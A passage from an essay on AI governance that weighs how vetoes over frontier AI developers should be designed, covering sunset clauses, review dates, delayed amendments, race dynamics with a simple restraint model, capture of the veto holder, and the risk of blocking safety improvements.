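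A sunset clause ends a veto on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) favours periodic reauthorisation of powers over AI, by analogy with emergency powers that lapse unless a legislature renews them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends sunset clauses as a guard against abuse by the state. But a developer can wait out a veto it dislikes, much as buyers of Britain's regional electricity companies waited for the golden shares to expire.

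A review date avoids some of this, because the veto continues until somebody votes to change it. At the Dutch postal company PostNL, a foundation like KPN's can also take preference shares at once, but shareholders must meet within twelve months of the first issue to consider buying back or cancelling them.

A sunset clause usually lifts restrictions, but under the chip proposal, chips revert to a stricter baseline set of rules if the approved rules expire. A veto could work the same way. Unless the parties renewed its terms, the developer would be allowed to keep running its approved models but not to train or transfer more capable ones. The developer would then have as much reason as the holder to attend the review. The proposal notes, however, that major states would probably not accept a fallback that kept them out of frontier research indefinitely.

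A legislature can also weaken a veto without any action by the company. Until 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting shares to abandon its public purpose. The legislature then reduced the requirement to an ordinary majority, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Companies that had relied on the statute lost the protection without a vote, while those with the two-thirds rule in their own charters kept it. Four years later the same legislature made contractual vetoes easier to create, so changes in the law do not always favour management. A developer should copy any statutory protection it depends on into its charter, although a new statute could override that too.

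### A veto nobody can remove, or one that can correct its mistakes

Permanent vetoes become riskier with age. Suppose, using invented figures, that a holder has a 3% chance each year of becoming captured, incompetent or wrong about the technology, and that nobody can replace it. The chance that this has happened after 20 years is 46%. If reviewers instead meet every five years, and the developer has a 10% chance each time of persuading them to scrap a veto that is still needed, the chance of losing it after four reviews is 34%. Neither risk is small, and a drafter who eliminates one will usually increase the other.

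The trade-off is less severe if different parts of the veto have different rules for changing them. Replacing a bad trustee should be easier than abolishing the trust. An agency could update test thresholds each year after a public consultation, while a change to the list of protected decisions might need the agreement of the veto holder, the shareholders and an attorney general. Magnum used rules about individual directors to empty Ben & Jerry's independent board, so a company should not be able to set eligibility rules on its own.

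Delaying changes to the veto may be the most useful safeguard. If an amendment took effect two years after the vote, and never applied to a decision already under review, the developer could still escape a bad veto. But it would gain little by removing a good one to push through a particular deal, because AI models go out of date quickly and the model it wanted to sell would have lost much of its commercial value by then. Two years would also give the public, a court or a legislature time to respond. The drawback is that a holder who was blocking something urgent could keep blocking it during that time, so the delay should be shorter when a court finds that the holder has acted in bad faith.

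### If one firm stops, others may continue

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a laboratory that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also predicts that strict rules will push some development into countries with weaker ones.

Sahoo and colleagues offer a simple model of this problem. Each developer chooses a level of restraint, *r*, between 0 and 1, and its payoff depends on its rivals' average restraint, *r̄*:

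0.8(1 − *r*)*r̄* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The first term is the advantage of being reckless while others hold back, the second is the gain in reputation from restraint, and the third is its cost. A developer does best by choosing *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*r̄*) ÷ 1.2. When every developer follows this rule, they all settle at *r* = 0.15.

If a veto forces one of two developers up to full restraint, the formula gives the other a negative number, so its restraint drops to zero. Average restraint still rises from 0.15 to 0.5. The veto therefore does some good if the danger depends on the total amount of reckless work, but it makes things worse if the danger depends on the least careful developer. The coefficients are arbitrary, and the model assumes that developers care only about these three things, but it shows why the kind of danger matters.

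The objection has less force against a veto over transfers. If a trust stops Northmere, the invented developer, from giving its weights to a cloud company with poor security, the weights can be stolen from one fewer place, and no rival gains a reason to be careless. The objection is much stronger against a veto over training, because a rival can train a similar model. That part of the veto needs a statute covering every domestic developer, and eventually agreements with other countries. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests loosely harmonised rules, backed by export controls. Rivalry does not rule out mutual checks. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union opened their missile bases to each other's inspectors.

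### The holder may become too powerful

Whoever holds a veto over the most capable AI models can ask for something in return for approving them. A government might want a model that helps it watch its opponents, and a trust might favour the developer its trustees used to work for. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* lists four risks, including abuse by the state, excessive burdens on small and open-source developers, and capture by large developers. Sahoo and colleagues, who support vetoes, concede that hostile actors might capture them.

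A veto that can only stop a decision is less dangerous than a power to give orders, but the threat of a refusal can work almost like an order, as it did at Granite City. The terms could forbid the holder to accept anything in exchange for consent, including donations, jobs and changes to unrelated products. They could also limit refusals to published grounds and require a written decision that the developer can appeal. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adds limits on what the state may do with the information it collects. These limits are easier to enforce against an agency or a trust than against a president, so the case for giving ministers the veto is weakest when they already control the police, the army and the regulators.

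A veto moves some power from a developer's managers to the veto holder. Without it, a handful of founders and executives make the same decisions, often in private. Defenders of a veto therefore have to show that its holder is more accountable than those managers, not that the holder is harmless.

### Blocking decisions that would make AI safer

Northmere might need to patch a dangerous model quickly, share its weights with outside researchers looking for faults, or merge with a more careful competitor. A veto over changes, copies and mergers would apply to all three. Seger and colleagues accept that even open publication allows more outside oversight, although they think extreme risks may outweigh this benefit for some highly capable models.

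If one in twenty of the 950 harmless decisions in the two-holder example were a safety improvement, the either-may-block rule would stop about 13 of those improvements. Depending on how much each improvement matters, that could be a large loss for catching seven more harmful decisions than the trust would catch alone.

Much of the problem disappears if steps that only reduce risk never need consent. Northmere should be free to switch a model off, restrict access, add a safeguard or stop a training run, and should only have to tell the trust afterwards. It might label a risky update a safety patch, so evaluators would need to check a sample of these patches and reverse any that were mislabelled. Sharing weights with researchers adds a risk, but the trust could approve a secure facility once instead of judging each project.

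A trust that holds the veto may refuse too often, because people will blame it for a disaster it allowed but will rarely notice a cure or a safety tool it delayed. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging people by bad outcomes alone produces "the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick". They would judge a decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time. A veto holder could apply the same standard to its refusals by having outsiders re-examine a random sample each year and publishing how many it should have approved.
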